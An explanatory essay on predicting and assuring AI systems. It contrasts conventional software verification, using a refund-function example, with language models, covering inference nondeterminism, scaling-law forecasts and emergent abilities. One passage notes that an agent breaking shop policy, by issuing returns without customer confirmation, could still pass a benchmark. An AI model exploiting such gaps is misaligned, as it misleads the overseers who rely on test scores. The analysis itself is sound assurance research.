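# Can the behaviour of AI systems trained on internet data or fed live data be predicted and assured?

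## How conventional software is assured, and how a learned system is built

Software assurance is the branch of engineering concerned with showing, in advance and for good reasons, that a program will do its job without causing unacceptable harm. Its methods were developed for conventional software, such as flight controls or railway signalling, in which programmers write the behaviour as explicit instructions. A learned system instead gets its behaviour from a very large set of numbers, which its developers fit to data, often text and images from across the open internet, and surround with ordinary software. Learned systems include chatbots and self-driving cars, and most also act on live input, meaning data that arrives after release, such as a customer's message, a web page or a camera image. The developers have not written down what the system should do with each of these inputs. How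 well they can predict its behaviour and justify confidence in it depends on how much of the older method still applies.

### From a hazard to working code

An online shop might want a program to decide refunds. Its policy is that a customer who sends an item back within 30 days of delivery gets the purchase price back.

The engineers begin by identifying hazards. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance that carries too high a risk of harm or another unwanted result. Here the shop might pay twice for one order, or pay a stranger. The engineers design the program to eliminate a hazard where they can. For example, if the program can send money only to the card that paid for the order, a stranger gains little by asking. Where they can't eliminate a hazard, they reduce it, for example by recording every payout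 and checking the record before the next one. That check creates a new hazard, since the record may be out of date, so the engineers repeat the process for that hazard.

These rounds lead to a requirement, which describes the change that the program should bring about in the world: every customer who sends an item back in time receives the price paid, once. A specification restates this as behaviour of the program, precisely enough for someone to check the program against it. Write *p* for the price paid, *r* for the amount already refunded and *d* for the number of days from the courier's delivery scan to the warehouse's arrival scan. Then

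payout = *p* − *r* if 0 ≤ *d* ≤ 30, and 0 otherwise.

A programmer can turn that line into code in a few minutes, but the line is wrong. If a customer posts a parcel on day 29 and it reaches the warehouse on day 33, the customer has kept to the policy but the program pays nothing.

Mistakes at this step, in translating the language of the world into the language of the machine, are old and can be dangerous. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells a case that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson described forty years ago. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was supposed to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst. The system engineers had used "controlled variables" to mean temperature and pressure, but the programmers had taken it to include the valve setting. The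 computer therefore left the valve as it was, and the reactor overheated.

Verification checks a system against its specification. Validation checks more broadly that both the system and the specification serve the real purpose safely. NASA's systems engineering handbook sums up the two in the questions "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" It lists four verification methods: test, analysis, inspection and demonstration. Together they can check the refund function almost completely. A reviewer can read every line, a tester can try days −1, 0, 30 and 31, where an off-by-one error would show, and a short proof can cover all the other values. None of this would reveal the problem with the late parcel, because the code matches its specification. Validation might reveal it, if the shop ran the program on last year's returns and asked its staff which decisions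 looked unfair. NASA's software rules require the project manager to validate the requirements themselves against the environment in which the customer will use the software.

Bloomfield and Rushby define verification slightly more broadly, to include comparing the specification with the requirements. They also add a check for "innocuity", meaning that any part of the program that no requirement called for, such as unused library code, must do no harm.

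Before release, the designer of the refund function knows what inputs it accepts, and what it will pay for each of them and why. The designer also knows that the function is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs will always give the same payout. Other things remain unknown, such as whether the courier scans parcels promptly or how many customers will send things back. Assurance means grounds for justified confidence that a stated claim holds, such as the claim that the function never pays out more than the customer paid. For dangerous systems, engineers set out those grounds in a structured argument called a safety case.

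Conventional software still fails, and sometimes the code is not at fault. In July 2024 a flawed configuration file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. By Shaw's summary of CrowdStrike's first analysis, the company had validated the code in February, and the July release contained only data. Shaw thinks engineers mostly "satisfice", working until a result is good enough for its purpose, and that they should decide for each project how good that has to be. That decision depends on assumptions. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) lists those of traditional safety engineering: a responsible human can take over, the system behaves deterministically and so can be tested, its operating context is well defined, and a correct and complete specification exists before operation starts.

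### The conditions a claim covers

The car industry calls the operating context the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions a vehicle, or one of its driving features, is designed for. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* takes this definition from the industry standard SAE J3016. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, filed such a domain with California's utilities regulator in August. It covers all road types and speed limits, including in rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the roadway.

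Writing the domain down is easier than showing that the vehicle keeps to it. Under the York guidance, a developer must show that the vehicle drives safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by putting itself in a minimum-risk condition. Someone therefore has to define "widespread" snow in terms that sensors and software can detect, and the software that interprets a self-driving car's sensor data is usually learned. This is a practical matter in Denver, where Waymo opened driverless rides in 2026 and which averages about 56 inches of snow a year, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. Waymo did not say whether its cars would drive in snow.

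The refund function also has an operational design domain, though few shops would write it down. It covers orders in the shop's own database that are in one currency and have one delivery date each.

### How a language model is made and run

A language model is a program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI for policymakers, divides the making of such a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data, an immense number of examples from across the internet. Then comes pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At each position in the text the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights, the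 numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the model, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training looks for weights *w* that make

L(*w*) = − Σₜ log P_w(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

small, where xₜ is the token at position *t*. Nothing in that sum refers to truth or safety.

Developers steer the model mainly in post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, outputs that a checker can confirm. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with other software (a chat window, filters, web access), release the system, and keep updating it.

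Training produces a set of weights, up to billions of them, and no particular group of them corresponds to a refund rule. Bloomfield and Rushby see a break here with the older method, in which engineers can state and verify why a conventional system is safe. The makers of a learned system instead hope that if it works on its training examples, it will also work on similar ones. Rueß and Burton treat the training data as the specification of a learned component, a set of points that the function should pass through. The data do not specify what the function should do between those points, and Rueß and Burton add that the trained network may miss some of the points as well.

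To answer a message, the surrounding software assembles a context, which holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the task needs. From this the model computes a score zᵢ for each token *i*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(*i*) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

It draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. This random draw is called sampling, and T is the temperature. Suppose "approved", "declined" and "pending" are the only candidates, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their chances are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5, the chance of "approved" rises to 87 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the temperature falls towards zero.

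Setting the temperature to zero does not make every run the same in practice. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues did so wherever they could in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), ran each task five times and still found that outcomes differed. They trace the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and the number of other requests the server is processing. They could not adjust the temperature of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

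A language model by itself only produces text. Tools are functions that the surrounding software can run, such as looking up an order. When the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, the software runs the matching function and adds the result to the model's context. An agent is a system that works through a task in a series of such steps.

### The refund assistant

Suppose the shop replaces its function with an agent, a refund assistant that handles one million customer messages a month. It reads account records and live web pages, such as a courier's tracking page, and can issue refunds. This message volume is realistic. Microsoft, in a story about its customer Air India, reports that the airline's assistant handles about 40,000 queries a day, including refund requests, which is 1.2 million in a 30-day month.

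*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of such an assistant in a simulated shop with 1,000 orders, a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which could change the database. A second language model played the customer. The tools were conventional, deterministic code. They enforced some of the rules, for example by returning an error if a payment method was missing from the customer's profile. Other rules were written only in the policy. In a companion airline simulation, for example, the agent had to work out from the policy how many bags a passenger must pay for and enter the number itself.

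People who ask whether an assistant like this is predictable may be asking any of three questions. One is what exact words it will produce, which is hard to predict. If the most likely token had a 90 per cent chance of being chosen at each of 100 steps, the reply made up of those tokens would appear about once in 38,000 runs.

A shop will usually care more about validity, meaning whether the result is acceptable by some chosen measure. Yao and colleagues compared the final state of the database with the one correct outcome and checked that the replies contained the necessary facts, such as the amount of a refund, so many different conversations could pass. But as they point out, an agent that broke the policy by issuing a return without first getting the customer's confirmation could still score full marks by this measure.

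A shop can also ask how often the assistant will fail across the million messages. It might be unable to foresee any single reply and yet have good grounds to expect about 200 wrong refunds next month, much as an insurer expects a number of fires without knowing which houses will burn. Predictability, roughly how well a given predictor can anticipate a stated outcome, can therefore be low for the wording of a reply and high for the failure rate. But the rate alone does not show how serious the failures are. At the 97 per cent success rate that Microsoft gives for Air India, 30,000 contacts in a million would end some other way, and it matters whether those are handovers to staff or wrong payments. Rabanser and colleagues add that an average success rate does not distinguish an agent that always fails on the same requests from one that fails at random. In their customer-service tests, wrong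 charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

These questions arise from four sources of uncertainty. The first is the open world, which produces messages, web pages and events that nobody listed beforehand. The second is the learned function, the mapping from context to probabilities that training produced, which may handle an unfamiliar case in a way nobody chose. The third is variation between runs, which can give two customers different answers to the same message. The fourth is change to the system itself after release, as when a supplier updates the model or the shop edits its instructions.

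Engineers disagree about the main obstacle to assurance. Shaw cites the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who holds that machine learning breaks the V-model, the standard scheme that pairs each stage of design with a stage of checking. His reason is that the V-model needs rigour and machine learning is probabilistic. *What's Really Different with AI?*, a 2025 paper on automated driving, argues that the root problem is the open context, which affects every automated driving system regardless of how it uses machine learning. The refund example gives some support to both views. The 30-day function uses no machine learning and does not vary between runs, and its designer could check it almost completely. But if the same hand-written function had to read a live web page, its designer could no longer list the possible inputs.

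## Determinism and what separates learned systems from conventional software

Randomness is a common explanation of why the refund assistant is harder to assure than the refund function, but it is only part of the difference. The function, like ordinary software generally, is deterministic, so it always gives the same payout for the same inputs, while the assistant draws its words at random. Engineers now largely know how to remove that randomness so that the assistant always gives the same reply to the same input. Even then, its designer can't say in advance what it will do with most messages.

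### A fair die and a hash function

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of digits. It is deterministic, so the same text gives the same string on every machine. But cryptographers design these functions so that changing one letter flips about half the bits of the output, and the only practical way to find the output for a new text is to run the function. Rolls of a fair die are random, so nobody can predict the next one, but in 600 rolls the expected number of sixes is 100, and the count will fall between 82 and 118 about 95 per cent of the time.

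Whether a system is deterministic depends only on the system, but how predictable it is also depends on what someone wants to know about it and what they already know.

Conventional programs can also vary from run to run, because parts of them often run at the same time. Suppose the shop runs its refund function on two servers and a customer clicks the button twice. If both servers look up the amount already refunded before either has recorded a payout, both read zero and the shop pays twice. If the second click comes half a second later, the shop pays once. Each copy of the function is deterministic, but the outcome depends on timing. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of 100 processor cores that each add a number to a shared total as soon as they finish. The order of the additions can change from run to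 run, and so can the last digits of the total.

A language model's random draws are also less random than they sound. The software usually makes them with a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the output of one model call as

Y = D(P(S), R),

where S is everything the model has been given, P turns it into token probabilities, D is the procedure that picks tokens, and R is the state of the generator. If an operator fixes all of these, along with the weights and the details of the arithmetic, the same Y comes out every time. The seed is easy to keep. The arithmetic is harder.

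### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the seed no longer matters. Answers still vary because of the way computers add. They store most of a model's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. With three significant digits, adding 1000, 4 and 4 gives two different totals:

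(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

In the first line, the computer rounds 1004 down to 1000 after each addition. In the second, it adds the two fours first, and their sum is large enough to change the rounded result. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, summed them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

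Many people had blamed the changes in order on the racing cores described above. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics chip, and the results were identical to the last bit. When a language model produces text, its calculations normally involve no sums whose order depends on which core finishes first.

The order of the additions changes because of other people's requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the work in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If a request is alone in its batch, the chip splits the sum between two processing units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, there is enough work to give each unit whole sums, which it adds from left to right as ((a +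 b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in their last digits.

Whether such a server is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. If the input is the whole batch, the same input always gives the same output. But each customer sends only one request and can't see the others, so for the customer the output depends on how busy the server is.

A difference in the last digits usually changes nothing. Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured how far it moves the token probabilities in *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026). They ran exam questions 50 times in batches with other questions, on four models and four kinds of chip. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably. The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains this. With only two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes the first token's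 probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ, which is a quarter of δ when *p* is 0.5 and about a hundredth of δ when *p* is 0.99. The variation grew with batch size but hardly depended on model size, which ranged from 270 million to 12 billion weights.

So a tiny change matters when the top tokens are nearly tied, because it can change which one ranks first. A single different token can change the rest of the reply, since it becomes part of the context for everything after it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of a reply often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but they had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

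Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company replaced the routines that do the adding with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the size of the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical.

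Queens is part of New York City, so both versions were right at that point. But the variation can change the substance of an answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 per cent.

The closest case to the refund assistant comes from medical regulation. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) had models judge whether the documents for a blood glucose meter met a given requirement. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to 14 commercial deployments (seven models, each through two suppliers' services) and repeated each request five times a day for two days. Twelve of the 14 deployments changed their verdict on at least one prompt. In five runs of one prompt on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered once that the requirement was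 satisfied, once that it was not, and three times that it could not tell.

Much of this variation may be ordinary sampling, since eight of the deployments could not be set to a temperature of zero. Suzuki's test on his own server isolates the effect of batching. With batch invariance off, an open model changed its verdict on five of the 70 prompts and its wording on 58. With batch invariance on, all 350 replies were identical to those he got by sending the prompts one at a time.

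### What repeatable answers cost

The first fixes slowed models down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the batch-invariant routines, and 42 seconds after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, and recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. On larger models, Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant routines could cut the number of tokens a server produced by up to 74 per cent.

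Engineers have since found more efficient methods. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast routines but pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries while the model writes replies, so that the order of addition never changes. This produced 15 to 324 per cent more tokens than batch-invariant routines, but it wastes computation when there are few real requests. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch size and needs extra computation for the padding.

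Gond and colleagues let the server run normally, recheck each stretch of tokens under fixed conditions, and return to the last matching token if the results differ. Only requests that need repeatable answers need this extra computation. By contrast, in SGLang's own deterministic mode, a single such request in a batch of 11 slowed the whole batch from 931 tokens a second to 415. *MarginGate* (2026) limits the rechecking to steps where the two leading tokens are nearly tied, which were 15 and 19 per cent of steps on the two models tested.

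Determinism now adds little overhead in some settings. In November 2026 Xin and colleagues reported delays per token of 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes already in use. They keep the fast routines but choose which ones the server will use before it starts, so the batch no longer affects the choice. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant routines into a major model from the start, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal.

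These methods are meant to give the same answer only while the model, the software and the hardware stay the same. When Suzuki moved his system to a different type of graphics chip, 34 of 776 verdicts changed. Answers can also vary when all three stay the same. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, a similar program. They varied the batch, how the server split long prompts, and whether it reused stored results. For one Llama model, most of the modes passed every test. For one Gemma model, every mode failed some tests of each kind. Qin and colleagues then built their own server with a computer-checked proof of repeatability, and its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

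For an agent, the arithmetic is only part of the problem. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed doesn't stop a web page from changing or a request to another service from timing out. To replay a conversation with the refund assistant, the shop would have to record what every tool returned and feed those results back to the assistant.

### What repeatability is good for

Suppose a customer complains about a refusal. If the shop can reproduce the conversation exactly, an engineer can look for a fault the way programmers normally do, by changing one thing at a time until the decision changes. An auditor can also check that the recorded system produces the recorded decision.

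Repeatability also makes changes easier to control. If the shop rewrites a line of its instructions and reruns last month's messages, any decision that differs must be due to the new line. Suzuki notes that if the assistant's answers vary between runs, a single difference might be ordinary variation, and the shop would need repeated runs to find out. He adds that a difference found in the comparison may not be meaningful, as the change of chip showed.

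Qin and colleagues say explicitly that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong output. An assistant that misreads the 30-day rule in a customer's message will misread it every time it gets that message. Determinism also has a small drawback. Researchers use disagreement between runs as a sign that a model is unsure, and a system that always repeats itself doesn't give that sign unless someone deliberately varies its settings.

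Repeatability also doesn't help the designer much in predicting how the assistant will handle new messages. As with the hash function, anyone can find out what the assistant does with a given message by running it, but the next customer may phrase the request differently, and changing even a few words makes a new input. There are also mathematical limits on what anyone can prove in advance about programs in general. A shop may not need identical replies anyway, if other software controls what the assistant can do with them.

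### How much of the difficulty comes from the open world

If determinism is not the dividing line, the difficulty may lie in where these systems work. Marcus Nolte and colleagues, from TU Braunschweig and companies including Mercedes-Benz and Infineon, argue for this in *What's Really Different with AI?*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A safe system is one without unreasonable risk, and risk comes from uncertainty.
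2. A system that works in the open world will meet situations that its developers did not foresee, and will see them through imperfect sensors.
3. This is so however the developers have built the system.
4. Careful analysis can reduce the uncertainty but never remove all of it.

So some risk always remains, and someone has to judge whether it is acceptable. It also follows that much of the difficulty in assuring self-driving cars would exist even if they used no machine learning.

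In their example, a car drives past a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The danger is that the car stays in its lane, going too fast to stop in time. An engineer who looks for the cause finds that the description of the world doesn't mention that parked vehicles can hide people. This omission would mislead a programmer writing rules by hand just as much. If a learned component handles perception, the omission also becomes a gap in its training data, and the developers need examples in which someone has labelled the hidden areas.

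Nolte and colleagues use this to reply to Koopman's remark that machine learning breaks the V-model. In Koopman's view, disciplined engineering gives people good reason to believe a system is safe before testing begins, and the tests then confirm or refute that belief. If the system's behaviour comes from data, the early stages no longer provide that reason, so more of the evidence for safety has to come from the tests. Nolte and colleagues accept this account but say that the open world also weakens the prior belief. They propose studying the environment, writing down what the design assumes about it, and continuing to check those assumptions after release. If one turns out to be badly wrong, the company may have to take its whole fleet off the road.

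The four premises are hard to dispute, but the word "much" in the conclusion is weaker. The argument shows that the open world is enough to make assurance difficult, but not how much difficulty learning adds. When two systems meet the same unforeseen event, an engineer may still be able to predict one system's behaviour better than the other's.

Suppose the courier redesigns its tracking page. A hand-written program that looks for the delivery date in a fixed place finds nothing there and reports an error, and its author could have warned the shop that this would happen. A learned system may well find the date in its new place, or it may pick up the estimated date instead of the actual one. Nobody could tell from its weights which it would do.

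The comparison between learned and hand-written software is also partly hypothetical, because many open-world tasks have no hand-written alternative. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, recalls that for decades, until machine learning, machines could not reliably recognise a pedestrian on a crowded street or decipher a handwritten note. Developers use learned systems largely because the world is too varied for hand-written rules, so in practice the difficulties of a varied world and of learned software tend to occur together.

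### What is different about a learned function

Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that learning brings problems of its own. They adopt a definition from ISO/PAS 8800, a standard on AI in road vehicles, by which an AI model makes its predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". The refund function is completely defined by human knowledge. Anyone who wants to know why it refused a parcel on day 31 can trace the number 30 in the code to the specification, and from there to the shop's policy. Nobody can trace the weights of a learned model back to a specification and a policy in this way.

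Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, describes a related difficulty in reproducing language models. An outsider can often rebuild conventional software from its published source code and check that the result matches the released version bit for bit. A language model's weights depend on the training code, data, settings, random numbers drawn during training, supporting software and hardware, and even if the developer publishes all of these, someone else is not guaranteed to get the same weights.

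Hatta thinks exact rebuilding is difficult but possible. He cites researchers who reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly, and the US Software Engineering Institute's view that people often overstate how non-deterministic machine learning is. But a perfect rebuild would show only which data and code the weights came from, not why the assistant refuses a particular refund. The lack of a traceable link between requirements and behaviour is therefore a separate problem from randomness.

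Learned systems also differ from conventional software in that testers don't know in advance which small changes in the input will cause large changes in the output. The main strength of learned systems is that they can represent almost any relationship between inputs and outputs, and Nolte and colleagues note that the same flexibility means a slight change in the input can produce a large change in the output. Conventional software can also change abruptly. The refund function pays the full price on day 30 and nothing on day 31, and a hash function's output changes completely with almost any change in its input. But the refund function's cutoff is in its specification, so a tester knows where to look. There is no such specification for a learned function, and a tester who has tried two similar messages can't assume that a third one between them is safe.

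It can also be hard to know what counts as a right answer. Developers can check a sorted list or the result of the refund formula against a mathematical condition. No such condition exists for recognising a pedestrian or answering a complaint, so they check a pedestrian detector, for example, against labels that people have supplied. The detector's accuracy on labelled test images does not by itself show how often the car will hit someone, and Nolte and colleagues cite a call for research on connecting accuracy to safety.

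Sifakis goes further and argues that looking at an AI agent's behaviour is not enough. If an agent says that the Earth is flat, an observer can't tell whether it is lying or mistaken without knowing what information it has. Similarly, an agent that runs a red light may not know the rule, or may know it but give something else priority. Sifakis calls properties that concern an agent's knowledge and reasoning cognitive, and he thinks trust depends on them. An agent may behave well in one set of situations without having the knowledge it needs in others that look similar.

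The reason for a mistake would also matter to the shop. If the assistant refunds a late parcel because it miscounted the days, the shop should expect more errors with dates, whereas a refund given because the customer pleaded should lead it to expect more customers to plead. Sifakis's proposal is difficult to apply because it requires access to an agent's internal processes, or well-founded inferences about them, and he describes these systems as opaque.

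The lack of a mathematical test comes from the tasks that developers now give to learned systems, and not strictly from learning itself. A hand-written spam filter had the same problem, because people disagree about what spam is. The problem affects even the simplest claims about learned systems, such as how often they fail. Sifakis puts the standard for safety-critical systems at around one failure in 100 million hours of operation, and says that AI components alone can't currently guarantee it. People have to agree on what a failure is before they can count failures. For the refund assistant, that is easy in the case of payments, since a few lines of ordinary code can check that it never pays out more than the customer paid. But two experienced members of staff might disagree about whether it understood an angry message correctly or answered it fairly.

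## What training on open internet data leaves unknown

A programmer wrote the refund function from a one-line specification. A language model's training data is the closest thing it has to a specification. Developers choose the sources, the filters that discard unwanted documents, and the training objective, but nobody has read all the data. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at Apple on up to 350 billion tokens, in a mixture of 75 per cent web text, 15 per cent program code and 10 per cent mathematics. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 2,000 years to read that much text, and developers of the largest models use far more.

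### Data in place of a specification

Before chatbots were common, engineers working on safety-critical systems were already debating whether training data could stand in for a specification. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) accepts that nobody can write a learned model's design in advance, but suggests that designing the training data can indirectly make up for the missing specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers this inadequate because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases. The condition 0 ≤ *d* ≤ 30 applies to every parcel that could be returned, whereas a record of a million past refunds covers only those parcels. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that training can't also serve as verification, because it fits the model to the training examples by design. Good results on those examples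 therefore provide little assurance.

For a narrow task, engineers can close part of the gap by listing the conditions that matter, such as darkness, rain and crowds for a pedestrian detector, and checking that the data cover each one. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) calls this a common way to get a partial specification. But in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), four of the practitioners interviewed said they had no guidelines for selecting data, and developers mostly found out what data they needed by experiment. The method also depends on knowing the task. Someone who collects text for a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a customer will use it for refunds or for chemistry homework, so they can't list the conditions to check.

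Training can also add behaviour that nobody wanted. Bloomfield and Rushby's innocuity check deals with unwanted behaviour in conventional software, where a reviewer can find and examine unused library code. For learned systems, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists the equivalent task as an open challenge, which is to identify the behaviours that training introduced and decide whether to accept them. Nearly everything a model learns from the open internet is extra in this sense. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game adapted from OpenAI's GPT-3 model. Players found that they could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs.

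### What developers can forecast before training

One property of a future model is quite predictable. This is its loss, the quantity −log P that pre-training makes small, averaged over all tokens. Over a wide range, loss falls with the amount of computation spent on training according to a power law, or scaling law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α),

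where C is the compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are constants that developers estimate from small models.

Suppose three small training runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 2.700, 2.591 and 2.494. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.109 and the second by 0.097, about 0.89 times as much. That ratio gives α = 0.05, and the losses then give L∞ = 1.7 and A = 1. The developers can now forecast the loss for a run with a million units, 10,000 times the largest they have tried, as 1.7 + 1,000,000^(−0.05) = 2.20. The probability the model typically assigns to the true next token would rise from 8 per cent in the 100-unit run to 11 per cent.

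According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, by fitting such a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. However, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that predictions from the widely used Chinchilla formula got worse as the gap in compute widened between the fitted models and the one being predicted. That formula treats the number of weights and the number of training tokens separately.

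The loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so it doesn't show how well a model will handle a specific task, such as answering a shop's customers about refunds. Ganguli and colleagues reported that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time. A model with 13 billion weights got 8 per cent right, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent right, although the loss had fallen smoothly as the models grew. They compared predicting the loss to predicting a season's average weather, which is easier than predicting the weather on a single day.

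OpenAI forecast how well GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, and the forecasts were good for most of them. But on a test called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they got bigger, and GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed that trend.

### Whether sudden abilities are real

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the sudden jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the models.

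A ten-digit answer illustrates their reply. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. If *p* rises steadily with model size, from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1 to 3 to 35 per cent. The ability then seems to appear suddenly on a graph of fully correct answers, even though the share of correct digits has grown steadily.

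This lets forecasters track how many digits small models get right before those models get any whole answer right. It is less useful to the shop, because a refund with one wrong digit is still the wrong amount.

Other researchers doubt that smoother scores explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some of these scores measure the wrong thing. In a multiple-choice test, a model can give the correct option a higher probability without getting any better at telling it from the wrong ones. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that jumps remain on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script.

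The most helpful evidence comes from training the same model many times. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add long numbers, using hundreds of random seeds. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle numbers longer than those in training and one that mostly couldn't. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size, so a researcher who trained only one model at each size might see a sudden jump. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure. The researchers also reset the last layers of a Qwen model with half a billion weights 80 times, retrained it each time on data that included exam questions, and found the same split. Some copies scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format, which a model three times the size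 learned every time.

Both sides of the dispute therefore seem partly right. A single model may acquire an ability all at once, while the chance that it does so changes smoothly and could in principle be forecast. But a developer who can afford to train its largest model only once could not be sure from such a forecast whether that model would gain the ability. It is also unclear how much luck matters for models that large, because these experiments used small ones to save money.

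### Forecasting a particular ability

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others it fell, went up and down, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in method could also change the trend. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one group's experiments and an irregular one in another's, although both had trained models on some of the same data.

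The Apple team got better results by predicting accuracy directly from compute. With Q as accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, they fitted

−log Q = A / C^α

to their smaller runs and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 tests was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics. However, Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. Their forecast starts once the ability has begun to show.

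*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) looks for early signs of ability by measuring how well a model predicts each token of an expert's written solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial step when given the steps before it. When used to forecast accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute, this method had roughly half the error of existing ones. It also ranked 18 reasoning models more accurately than their loss on ordinary web text did, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

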